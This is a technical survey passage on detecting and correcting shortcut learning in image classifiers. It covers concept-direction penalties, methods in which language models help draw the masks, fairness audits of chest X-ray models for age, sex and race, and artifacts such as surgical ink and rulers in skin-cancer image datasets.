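Stammer and colleagues created CLEVR-Hans for testing. It contains computer-generated scenes of simple solid objects, in versions with three classes (13,500 images) and seven classes (31,500 images). One class, for example, consists of scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder, but in the training images the large cube is always grey. Stammer and colleagues report that the explanations over the table exposed shortcuts that heatmaps could not, and that rejecting them corrected the model. The uncorrected model had learned the shortcuts even though it reasoned over named properties, so an interpretable design did not by itself prevent shortcut learning. The method saves labour, but someone must choose the columns and make sure the model can fill them in, and nobody can reject a cue that has no column.

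### Penalising a direction

Most photographs don't come with a table of objects, so RR-ClArC uses a concept activation vector as its training signal. In *From Hope to Safety* (2024), Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues add the square of the conceptual sensitivity from TCAV to the loss:

*L* = −log *p*(correct label) + λ (∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*)²

The network may still encode the concept, but its output should no longer change as the activations move along *v*. The related method P-ClArC instead removes the direction from the activations without retraining. For RR-ClArC, a person supplies examples with and without the shortcut, and the remaining steps are automatic.

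The result depends heavily on whether *v* points in the right direction. The earlier toy model scores a cow as *a*₁ + 3*a*₂, where *a*₁ is cow shape and *a*₂ is grass. With the correct vector (0, 1), the penalty is zero only when the weight on grass is zero. With the tilted vector (0.6, 0.8), the penalty is zero for the score 4*a*₁ − 3*a*₂, which still relies on grass but now counts it as evidence against a cow. Zero sensitivity along the penalised vector is therefore weak evidence that the model has been repaired.

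Two other methods from 2023 are meant to make concepts easier to obtain. In *Concept Distillation*, Gupta, Saini and Narayanan estimate a concept's vector in a larger pretrained network, which tends to represent concepts better, and map it into the network they want to correct. In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues start from a bank of concepts with example images. Their method, DISC, looks for concepts whose link with the label is unstable across parts of the training data, and mixes images of those concepts into the training set to weaken the link. Users don't have to say which concept is the shortcut, but it must be in the bank.

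### Correction without naming the shortcut

Ross and colleagues had already tried to avoid annotations in 2017. They trained a classifier, masked the pixels to which it was most sensitive, and trained another with those masks. They repeated this to get a series of classifiers that use different evidence, from which an expert picks the one with the best reasons. On Decoy MNIST, the second classifier matched the accuracy on plain digits without any information about the squares in the corners. By the last round, some classifiers relied on the squares again. The expert inspects a handful of models instead of marking a thousand images, but the method can only help if the shortcut and the object lie in different places.

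*Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) introduces concept-credible models, which are trained to rely on valid evidence. The method assumes that experts can name some concepts relevant to the task, such as the recognised signs of a disease. The simpler version first fits a model to these concepts, then uses the rest of the image only to explain what the concepts do not. It can still learn a shortcut that is correlated with valid concepts the experts left out. The other version trains on all the features together, with a penalty that favours the known concepts whenever other features carry the same information. Nobody has to foresee the shortcut, but the training images need reliable values for the valid concepts.

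Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), proposed by Bender, Anders and colleagues in 2023, requires less of the expert. An image generator alters a training image until the classifier changes its prediction. A teacher, which can be a person or another model, then labels the altered image. If the classifier has switched from "cow" to "camel" but the teacher still labels the image a cow, CFKD adds it to the training set with that label. The teacher must be able to recognise a cow but doesn't have to notice or name what the generator changed. CFKD can therefore correct a classifier's reliance on a cue that nobody suspected, provided the generator can alter that cue and leaves the rest of the image clear enough for the teacher to judge.

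### Language models that draw the masks

By 2026, vision-language models could do much of the marking. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues ask an expert only for a short description of each class. Their method selects the training images on which the classifier is most confident, assuming that shortcuts make decisions easy. It computes a heatmap for each image and groups the important pixels into clusters. GPT-4o then receives the image, clusters, label and description, and generates an explanation of whether each cluster covers something relevant. A second call to the model converts each explanation into a yes or no. The rejected clusters form an RRR mask for retraining the classifier.

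One test of the method used 1,000 knee X-rays, with letter tags on half of the images of healthy knees and 2.5% of those of arthritic knees. Of the images chosen by the selection step, 56% contained a tag, compared with 25% in a random sample. Worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 16 percentage points over seven runs, without a loss in overall accuracy. Discarding images until the groups were equal in size raised worst-group accuracy further, but it greatly reduced overall accuracy and required a group label for every image. The method also improved worst-group accuracy on skin photographs with coloured bandages.

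The quality of the masks depends on the language model.

| Model | Rejected clusters that contained part of a tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

Better masks gave larger gains, but masks that were wrong more often than right still helped. Part of the benefit may come from the slope penalty itself, regardless of where the mask applies it. Ross and colleagues note that the penalty can improve a network even when the mask covers the entire image. Retraining with random masks would separate this effect from the benefit of marking the right regions.

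On the knee images, GPT-4o could not identify which part of the knee mattered, so it rejected only the tags. On the skin images, it rejected everything outside the lesion, whether or not there was a bandage. That included shadows and reflections that nobody had mentioned, so a good description of the core feature can protect against unknown shortcuts outside it. Eighteen people with a data science background agreed with the choice of clusters 88% of the time. But the corrections are still pixel masks, and Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that core and spurious features cannot always be separated in space.

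### Reliance shaping

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) again used penalties on a direction, and tested them where the training data was no help. The paper comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Its method, reliance shaping, adds the average of ν² to the training objective, where ν measures how much a concept direction *v* affects the output. One choice of ν is the slope of the output along *v*, as in RR-ClArC. Another, called Shuffle, replaces an image's position along *v* with that of a different image and measures how much the output changes.

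The researchers built a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training images in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land. Methods that give rare groups more weight cannot work here, because the rare groups contain no images. To find the background direction, the researchers placed each of 64 other birds on both kinds of background and took the average difference between the two sets of activations. This required 128 images and no bird labels. They then retrained all layers of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network. Ordinary training gave 51.6% worst-group accuracy, and the penalties at the last layer gave between 93% and 97.7%.

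The 128 pictures contain much of the information that the training set lacks, since they show birds against the "wrong" background. Someone who can make such pairs could also label the birds and train on the pictures directly. Reliance shaping avoids this labelling, which is a greater advantage when the labels require an expert. It is less useful when nobody can add or remove the cue without changing the rest of the image.

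The choice of direction mattered more than the form of the penalty. With DINOv2 frozen, the same penalty gave about 90% worst-group accuracy when applied along the average difference, and about 80% when applied along the vector of a linear classifier trained to detect the background. So a direction that detects a concept well may be the wrong one to penalise, as in the toy example with the tilted vector.

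When Fel and colleagues retrained the whole network with a penalty on a fixed direction, the network's output stopped depending on that direction, but the earlier layers began to encode the background along a different one that the penalty didn't affect. A check that used only the original direction would have missed this. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps followed this change and raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

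The penalties also corrected the network in different ways. After training with the plain slope, the original direction still detected the background almost perfectly, so the network encoded the background without relying on it. A variant multiplies the slope by the strength of the background signal, and a network can bring that product to zero by no longer encoding the background. Training with this variant made images of the same bird class on land and on water nearly indistinguishable at the last layer. The plain slope is the better choice for a developer who wants to keep monitoring the background, although the penalties that gave the highest accuracy at that layer were among those that lost the signal.

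Fel and colleagues then applied the method to CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, using the chest drain as the shortcut for pneumothorax. All 576 training images with the condition showed a drain, and none of the 576 without it did. A linear classifier on top of a frozen medical network had 33.3% worst-group accuracy. Training the same classifier on data balanced between the groups gave 56.0%. Reliance shaping closed most of that gap with a direction computed from 600 X-rays labeled for drains, which is a lot of annotation for a training set of 1,152 images.

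To reduce the labour, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the medical network and kept the 120 features that best separated the two diagnoses. They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rate how likely each feature was to mark something other than evidence of pneumothorax. One version of the instructions mentioned tubes and drains. The other asked about spurious cues in general, and Claude picked out drains, electrode leads, printed text and image borders. They used the selected features to sort X-rays into pairs with a strong and a weak cue, and penalised up to eight directions derived from the pairs. Several of these runs matched or exceeded the 56.0% achieved by balanced training.

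Of these methods, this one comes closest to finding and correcting a shortcut without a person naming it, but people still helped in less visible ways. The researchers had used drain labels to balance the 600 X-rays that the features sorted, and they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images. The drain has also been a standard example of a shortcut since 2019, so the language model may well have been trained on text that describes it as one. Each test group had only 25 patients, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. Even balanced training was barely better than chance in its worst group.

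## Testing sensitivity to sex, race and skin tone, from 2018

A model clearly shouldn't use a chest drain as evidence of a collapsed lung. Whether it should use a patient's age, sex or race, which are known as protected attributes, is harder to judge. These attributes may be related to the disease, but a model that relies on them can make more mistakes for a whole group of people. Concept activation vectors gave researchers a way to test a trained network for sensitivity to protected attributes, but the scores are easy to misread.

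### Turning an attribute into a concept

An analyst can test a classifier for sensitivity to sex by computing a CAV from photographs of women. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* uses the class "doctor" as an example. A TCAV score near 0 for the concept "woman" would mean that moving the activations towards "woman" lowers the doctor score for almost every photograph of a doctor.

If the comparison images are random, many of them contain no people, so the concept activation vector (CAV) may mostly represent people in general. To make finer distinctions, Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs, which separate examples of one concept from examples of its alternatives. Their race concepts were African, Caucasian, East Asian and Latino.

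They tested GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used ImageNet classifiers whose labels include neither sex nor race. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", and a race concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball". The race signal grew stronger in layers closer to the output, while textures such as stripes were influential in earlier layers.

The ping-pong result supported an observation that Stock and Cisse had made in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) without choosing a concept first. They altered photographs in tiny steps to push a network, ResNet-101, towards a wrong answer. They called a photograph a prototype of its class if the network still classified it correctly after ten steps, and a criticism if the network misclassified it after one. They then inspected a selection of both for the class "basketball".

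| Basketball photographs | With at least one black person | With at least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

Black and white people appeared about equally often in the training photographs, but the network was most secure on photographs of black people. Stock and Cisse also collected pairs of similar pictures from the internet in which the main difference was skin colour. The network classified every picture with a black person as basketball and gave the others different labels. Photographs of different people also differ in clothing and pose, so these pairs are weaker evidence than an edit that changes only skin colour.

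Stock and Cisse suggest that black people appear more often in basketball photographs than in photographs of other classes. If so, counting people by race within the basketball class alone could not have revealed the link between race and the basketball label. Their method revealed it without a concept list, but only because a person looking at the photographs noticed it. They focused on race because people spot it easily.

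### How the scores can mislead

The photographs an analyst collects may not represent the attribute well. If the women in them are mostly young and indoors, the vector will partly represent youth and indoor settings. The significance test would not detect this, just as it would not detect the cows in the grass photographs. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) review earlier studies in *ICON decomposition* and report that concept scores can shift substantially after small changes to the examples.

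Even with well-chosen photographs, the vector can pick up a property that accompanies the attribute. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because of chief executives' suits. Rane and colleagues describe a similar problem in CelebA, where beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men. The vectors for the two concepts point in nearly the same direction, and moving a generated face towards "necktie" also adds a moustache. Stock and Cisse had observed that the network very often gave the ping-pong label to pictures of Asian people dressed in red, so a race concept could have scored highly for that label partly because of the clothing.

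Even a correct TCAV score has no threshold at which it indicates harm. The score ignores the size of each effect, so a high score may reflect effects too small to change any of the classifier's answers. Finding out whether the "apron" classifier treats men worse would require comparing how often it misses aprons worn by men and by women. Medical researchers have made this kind of comparison with chest X-rays.

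### Reading race from a chest X-ray

Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that a network can identify a patient's self-reported race from a medical image. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes such networks as far better than radiologists at this task. The 2022 finding raised the concern that disease classifiers use race as a shortcut, but it shows only that a network can extract race from an image. Glocker, Jones and colleagues examined whether disease classifiers use this information in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023).

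Yang and colleagues looked for a relationship between a network's encoding of an attribute and unequal errors. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the attribute, the training method and its settings. They measured encoding by freezing each network's features and training a new output layer to predict the attribute. For fairness, they compared how often the network missed disease in two groups, such as patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. These gaps reached 30% for age.

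Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age when recognising X-rays with no disease, 0.71 for race when detecting effusion (fluid around the lungs), and 0.59 for sex when detecting pneumothorax. These correlations suggest that the networks relied on the attributes, but a training method could change the encoding and the errors separately.

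### Changing how strongly a model encodes age

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, changed the encoding deliberately and measured what happened to fairness. Their method, ShorT, works as follows for age:

1. Train a network to detect a disease, freeze its features and train a linear model to predict age from them. A smaller average error means that the network encodes age more strongly.
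2. Measure how the network's accuracy changes with age. Fit one logistic regression to its yes-or-no answers for patients with the disease and another for patients without it, both with age as the only predictor. The average absolute size of the two age coefficients is the separation, *s*, and 0 means no trend with age.
3. Train new versions of the network with an extra output that predicts age. Multiply the training signal from this output by a positive number to strengthen the encoding of age in the shared features, or by a negative number to weaken it. Repeat this for 25 values with five random starts each, which gives 125 networks.
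4. Check that the networks cover a wide range of encoding, and measure the accuracy and separation of each. Exclude those with poor accuracy.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between encoding and separation. If unfairness consistently rises with encoding, the training procedure produces shortcut learning.

When *s* is small, it is roughly the relative change in performance per year of age. Over Δ*a* years, performance changes by a factor of exp(*s*Δ*a*), so a separation of 0.02 means a difference of about 22% per decade.

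Brown and colleagues used the NIH chest X-rays for their main experiment. Ordinary networks trained to detect an effusion encoded some information about age. The linear model predicted age from their features with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the mean age and 6.4 for a network trained to predict age. The researchers then removed some images to make age more or less predictive of an effusion.

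| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Average AUC | Correlation between age error and separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 (*p* = 0.016) |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Balanced | approximately none | 0.883 | 0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |

A negative correlation indicates a shortcut here, because a larger age error means weaker encoding. The biased data produced the clearest shortcut and the highest AUC, so choosing a model by AUC would have favoured the least fair one.

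The experiment also included networks that encoded age equally strongly but differed in fairness. Among networks that predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average difference in performance was 1.6% per decade for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data. So encoding alone could not show which networks were unfair. This is compatible with the correlations that Yang and colleagues found, because they compared networks trained on the same data for the same task, where networks that encode an attribute more strongly may well also use it more.

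Brown and colleagues also tested race in a classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, using X-rays from CheXpert. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (correlation 0.47), and some of the altered networks were fairer than the original without being less accurate. They also tested whether a skin classifier used age to recognise acne. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the classifier encoded age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. However, the correlation between age error and separation was −0.18, which was not significant (*p* = 0.075). They conclude that a shortcut does not appear to be the main cause of these performance differences, and that other possible causes include differences in how the condition looks or in the quality of labels and images.

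The acne correlation is close to the −0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data, so the two results differ less than the verdicts suggest. Brown and colleagues stress that ShorT detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure its strength. ShorT also evaluates a training method by training a family of related networks, so a hospital that buys a finished model cannot apply it without access to the training process. The developer also needs a record of the attribute for each patient.

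### Corrected models at new hospitals

A developer who finds a demographic shortcut can give underrepresented groups more weight or train the features so that another network cannot recover the attribute from them. (Linear erasure, a related approach, removes the attribute's direction from the activations.) Yang and colleagues compared five such methods with ordinary training. The rate at which ordinarily trained networks missed cardiomegaly differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Several corrected networks closed this gap with a similar AUC, as long as the test X-rays came from the same source as the training data.

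The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from other institutions. Networks with a high AUC at the original hospital generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness was less consistent. The correlation between fairness gaps at the original hospital and those elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, meaning that networks that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute had a negative correlation, and three more had only a weak positive one.

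One network learned to recognise disease-free X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert data. On Stanford X-rays, the rate at which it wrongly declared sick patients healthy differed by only 0.1 percentage points between women and men. On the Boston X-rays, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women, having risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. A test at the original hospital therefore cannot show that a correction will protect patients elsewhere. Yang and colleagues report that networks that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at new sites, so weak encoding is a useful criterion for choosing a model, though it doesn't prove that the model has no shortcut.

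### Testing many concepts together

ShorT requires a new set of networks for each attribute. Concept scores are much cheaper to compute, and in August 2026 Rane and colleagues proposed a way to make them more reliable. They identify three faults in methods that test one concept at a time:

- The score for a concept includes the effect of anything correlated with it, such as another concept or the diagnosis.
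- A list of scores gives no indication that an important concept is missing.
- Scores from different layers, or for different types of concept, are not on the same scale.

ICON decomposition divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the listed concepts. The analyst needs a few hundred images, each with a value for every concept and for the correct answer, which the method treats as another variable. Partial least squares, a statistical technique, finds a direction in the activations and a weighted combination of the variables that vary together as much as possible. The method subtracts this pair and finds the next, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total association.

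Within each pair, the method ranks the variables by weight and adds them to a regression one at a time. Each variable gets credit only for variance that the variables before it have not explained. Summed over all pairs, the shares satisfy

share(concept 1) + … + share(concept *q*) + share(correct answer) + unexplained = 1

Suppose a network's output depends only on sex, and the correlation between sex and income is 0.5. Tested alone, income explains 0.5² = 25% of the variance in the output. In ICON, sex enters first and explains all of the variance, leaving 0% for income.

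Rane and colleagues tested this on simulated images in which they knew the true shares. On a scale from 0 to 1, ICON's error was 0.22 at the layer before the output, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the output, an ordinary regression method was slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). The comparison is somewhat unfair to CAVs and to linear probes, which score a concept by how well a linear model can read it from the activations, because neither method's scores were meant to be shares of variance. A test on skin photographs avoids part of this problem. The researchers inserted a microscope lens into melanoma pictures and used them to audit a classifier trained on images without the lens. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while the linear probe gave it up to 12% as the lens's correlation with melanoma rose.

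Researchers trained two networks on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The first distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed more of the output to sex than to any other concept, and drinking status explained almost nothing beyond what sex explained. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex no longer predicted drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%. Most of the apparent signal of binge drinking in the brain had therefore depended on the link between drinking and sex.

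The second network predicted a person's age with an average error of 2.9 years. The linear probe again ranked sex highly, but ICON gave it a share of zero. To check these results, Rane and colleagues selected test participants among whom a concept was no longer correlated with age, and compared the network's error on them with its error on a matched control group.

| Concepts ranked highest by the probe, after age | ICON share of the output | Change in error |
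|---|---|---|
| Employment status | 0.0% | could not be tested |
| Sex | 0.0% | −0.002 years |
| Reaction time | 0.1% | +0.010 years |
| Household income | 0.0% | +0.024 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.1% | +0.038 years |

None of the changes was significant. Employment status could not be tested because none of the youngest participants were retired, which also explains why employment status is so easy to read from a network that predicts age. ICON attributed 77% of the output to age and left about 22% unexplained. The unexplained part could contain a shortcut missing from the list, or a listed concept encoded in a way that a linear method cannot capture, and ICON cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

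When two variables overlap, the data do not determine how to divide the credit they share, so ICON's rule of giving it to the variable with the larger weight is also a choice. This rule reduces false alarms, but it could hide a real shortcut that is almost perfectly correlated with the correct answer, because the shortcut's credit may go to the correct answer. An auditor can reduce this risk by using images in which the shortcut does not match the correct answer. Rane and colleagues recommend using a separate test to confirm any concept that ICON identifies.

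### When reliance is legitimate

Even a perfect measure of how much a model relies on an attribute would not establish that the model should stop using it. Brown and colleagues point out that breast cancer is more common in women, melanoma in people with lighter skin, and keloid scars in people with darker skin. A model may make better diagnoses with this information than without it. But a model that gives the attribute too much weight may miss the disease in patients who don't fit the pattern, such as a man with breast cancer or a dark-skinned person with melanoma.

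Removing an attribute can harm a group. Suppose, for example, that a disease affects 10% of older patients and 2% of younger ones, that the two groups are the same size, and that a shadow on the X-ray is five times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it.

| Patient with the shadow | Actual risk | Risk estimated without age |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 36% | 24% |
| Younger | 9% | 24% |

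The model without age underestimates the risk for older patients and overestimates it for younger ones. If a hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, it will miss older patients who need treatment. But if the model is used at a hospital where 6% of each group has the disease, 24% is the correct prediction for everyone, and the model that uses age is wrong for both groups.

Yang and colleagues found that when networks were used to recognise X-rays without disease, those with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. Equal error rates and equal calibration are different kinds of fairness, and theoretical work has shown that a model generally cannot achieve both when the disease is more common in some groups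 than in others.

Brown and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that worsens fairness without considerably improving performance. By this definition, the cardiomegaly classifier's use of race was a shortcut, since some networks were fairer and just as accurate. Brown and colleagues treat race as a social construct and consider almost any use of it in a diagnosis suspect, while age has known biological links to many diseases. Users must decide how much improvement is considerable, so two hospitals could disagree about whether the same model uses a shortcut.

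Several kinds of evidence would help to distinguish legitimate use of an attribute from a shortcut. A medical explanation for the link between the attribute and the disease supports legitimate use, especially if the link is equally strong at the hospitals that will use the model. Developers can also weaken the model's encoding of the attribute, as in ShorT, and measure accuracy and calibration for each group, including patients who are unusual for their group. If the gaps between groups shrink and no group gets worse predictions, the model did not need the attribute. If predictions for one group get worse, including at new hospitals, the attribute was probably useful.

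All these comparisons depend on correct diagnoses in the test data. If doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, the records will understate how common it is in that group. A model that assigns the group a lower risk will then appear well calibrated, and removing its reliance on the attribute will appear to reduce its accuracy.

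## Pen marks, rulers and other artifacts in skin images, from 2018

A patient's age may be a valid basis for a diagnosis, unlike a pen mark beside a mole. Such artifacts can still predict skin cancer, because doctors often leave them on the lesions that worry them. Most skin classifiers are meant to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from benign lesions such as moles. They use either ordinary photographs, known as clinical images, or dermoscopic images, which doctors take through an instrument that magnifies the lesion and shows deeper layers of the skin.

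### How artifacts enter the data

Dermatologists often mark a lesion with blue or purple ink before a biopsy, and they may hold a ruler against it if its size concerns them. Like a chest drain on an X-ray, the ink reflects what a doctor already suspected. The lens can also darken the corners of an image, and the gel between the instrument and the skin can leave bubbles. Coloured patches, the cue in the CDEP test, instead suggest a benign lesion because they appeared only in benign images from one source.

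Most of the research uses two public collections. By 2019 the ISIC Archive held more than 23,000 images from clinics in several countries, taken with various devices. The Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy is a teaching collection of just over 1,000 cases. Both overrepresent melanomas, because a representative sample would contain almost none. If one clinic contributes mostly melanomas and another mostly moles, any difference between their cameras predicts the diagnosis.

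The best-known early example concerns rulers. In *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (2018), Narla, Kuprel and colleagues noted that their classifier was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when the photograph contained a ruler. In their data, photographs with rulers were also more likely to show malignant lesions. This suggests a shortcut but doesn't establish one. Lesions that doctors measure probably look more dangerous, so a classifier that didn't rely on rulers could produce the same pattern. Distinguishing the two explanations requires adding or removing the ruler without changing the lesion.

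### The same moles with and without ink

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without marks from a violet surgical pen. They then cropped the images to the lesion to remove the marks. A network trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images and approved as a medical device in Europe scored the unmarked, marked and cropped sets. Specificity is the share of benign moles that the network classified as benign.

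| Images | Melanomas found | Specificity | Moles called melanoma | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 of 23 | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

Because every lesion served as its own comparison, differences between lesions can't explain the 41 extra false alarms. The AUC fell much less than the specificity. The network still ranked most melanomas above most moles, but the ink raised many moles' scores above the alarm threshold. Reporting only the AUC would have made the problem look minor.

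The network made fewer errors on the cropped images than on the unmarked ones. Cropping removes the surrounding skin as well as the ink and makes the lesion fill more of the picture, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of ink. Comparing the first two rows isolates it better. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network learned to associate ink with melanoma because the melanomas in the training images had ink beside them more often than the moles did, but this remains a conjecture.

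The same Heidelberg group later examined scale bars, which dermoscopes and their software add to images so that doctors can judge size. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues digitally superimposed bars from different manufacturers on images of the same 130 lesions, which gave seven sets of images including the originals. A digital overlay is a tighter test than a second photograph because nothing else in the image changes. Several of the bars caused more false alarms in a market-approved network trained on more than 150,000 images. *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, by Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues, still describes it as uncertain how well such networks cope with subtle variations in everyday images.

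### Diagnosis with the lesion covered

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, measured how much the images reveal about the diagnosis when the lesion is hidden, rather than testing for cues somebody had already thought of, such as ink and scale bars. They trained and tested networks on four versions of 2,594 ISIC images: unaltered, with the lesion blacked out but its outline visible, with a black box over the lesion, and with a larger box covering about 70% of the pixels.

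In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) repeated the experiment after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images, so that every picture had the same background. The table gives the AUC for each combination.

| What the network saw | Original background | Averaged background |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lesion | 0.863 | 0.815 |
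| Outline of the lesion only | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

With the largest box and the original background, the networks scored 0.711, higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had scored on 100 images with the lesions visible. The comparison is loose because the dermatologists saw different images, but a network should not come close to their score with the lesion covered. The networks did about as well (0.715) when the researchers trained them on ISIC and tested them on the Atlas. Completely black images gave 0.5, the score expected by chance.

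With the largest box and an averaged background, neither the lesion nor the skin around it is visible, so the AUC of 0.598 must come from the size and position of the box. The researchers used a larger box where the lesion required it and centred each box on its lesion, so some information about large and off-centre lesions survived. Size is a legitimate sign of melanoma, although the images have no common scale. Part of the surprising 0.711 therefore probably reflects the lesion itself, and the rest reflects the skin, artifacts and camera.

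These networks learned from images with the lesion covered, so they show which cues are available, as the chest X-rays without lungs did. A network trained on images that include the lesion might use the same cues less. In a companion experiment, however, Bissoto and colleagues gave networks a map of the patterns that dermatologists look for, such as streaks and globules. Networks trained on the maps did worse than networks trained on the skin around the lesion, and adding a map to the full image did not improve performance. The maps were fairly coarse, which may partly explain these results.

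### Why removing known artifacts did not clearly help

For the 2020 study, Bissoto and colleagues labelled all 2,594 ISIC images and 872 from the Atlas by hand for seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. Separate networks could detect each artifact easily, with AUCs between 0.853 and 0.982 on ISIC. But none had more than a modest correlation with malignancy. A network might combine many weak cues into a strong one, but Bissoto and colleagues think it more likely that the main cues are subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. In either case, a list of visible artifacts would miss much of the problem.

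They then tried to remove the seven artifacts from a network's features with a method called Learning Not to Learn. As in ShorT, the network gets extra outputs, here one for each artifact, and their training signal reaches the shared features with its sign reversed, to make the features encode the artifacts less.

Since an ordinary test set rewards the shortcut, Bissoto and colleagues built trap sets, in which each artifact's link to malignancy is strong in the training images and runs in the opposite direction in the test images. They also tested the networks on the Atlas. These are the AUCs for ResNet-18:

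| Training | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Averaged background | 0.624 | 0.705 | not reported |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

On the trap test, the correction raised the network's performance from worse than chance to about chance. The corrected network did somewhat better on the Atlas images, though the gain on the clinical ones was about as large as the variation between runs. Averaging the background worked best on the trap test but lowered accuracy on the Atlas, perhaps because the skin around a lesion contains useful context. It also can't remove a hair or a ruler that lies across the lesion. With a deeper network, the corrected version scored 0.701 on clinical images, against 0.634 for an uncorrected one, but the two had different architectures, so the correction may not explain the difference.

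The researchers then used their artifact detectors to label 25,331 images from a later ISIC collection, but training on those labels did not improve the method's results. Other teams have since tried different corrections on skin images. For example, Yan and colleagues (2023) rewrote a trained model's decisions, and Reveal to Revise alternates between finding artifacts and correcting for them.

### Dermatologists describe generated images

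If the important cues are subtle, an audit should not depend on a list drawn up in advance. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee had used generated images to find COVID-19 shortcuts, and they extended the idea with dermatologists. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, examined five classifiers: two from academic research (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), two phone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), and one that they built to imitate the winner of a melanoma competition. The preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, sets out the procedure:

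1. Train an image generator for each classifier, once on dermoscopic images and once on clinical ones. The generator learns to alter a photograph as little as possible while changing the classifier's answer, and to leave alone anything that doesn't affect the answer.
2. For each photograph, produce one version that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant.
3. Discard pairs that fail to get the intended answers or that contain visible flaws from the generator.
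4. Show the remaining pairs in random order to two dermatologists, who work separately and don't know which version is which. They say which one looks more like a melanoma and describe every difference in their own words.
5. Count how often each difference appears and whether it usually goes with the benign or the malignant version.

Comparing two generated images, rather than a generated image with the original, prevents changes the generator makes to every image from being mistaken for features the classifier uses. If the generator smooths the skin in everything it produces, both images will have smooth skin, so smoothness won't show up as a difference between them.

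In most pairs, the lesion was darker in one version. The classifiers generally associated darker lesions with melanoma, a sound cue that dermatologists also use. ModelDerm instead associated lighter lesions with melanoma in dermoscopic images, which were absent from its training data. Several classifiers also responded to atypical pigment networks and to the number of colours in the lesion.

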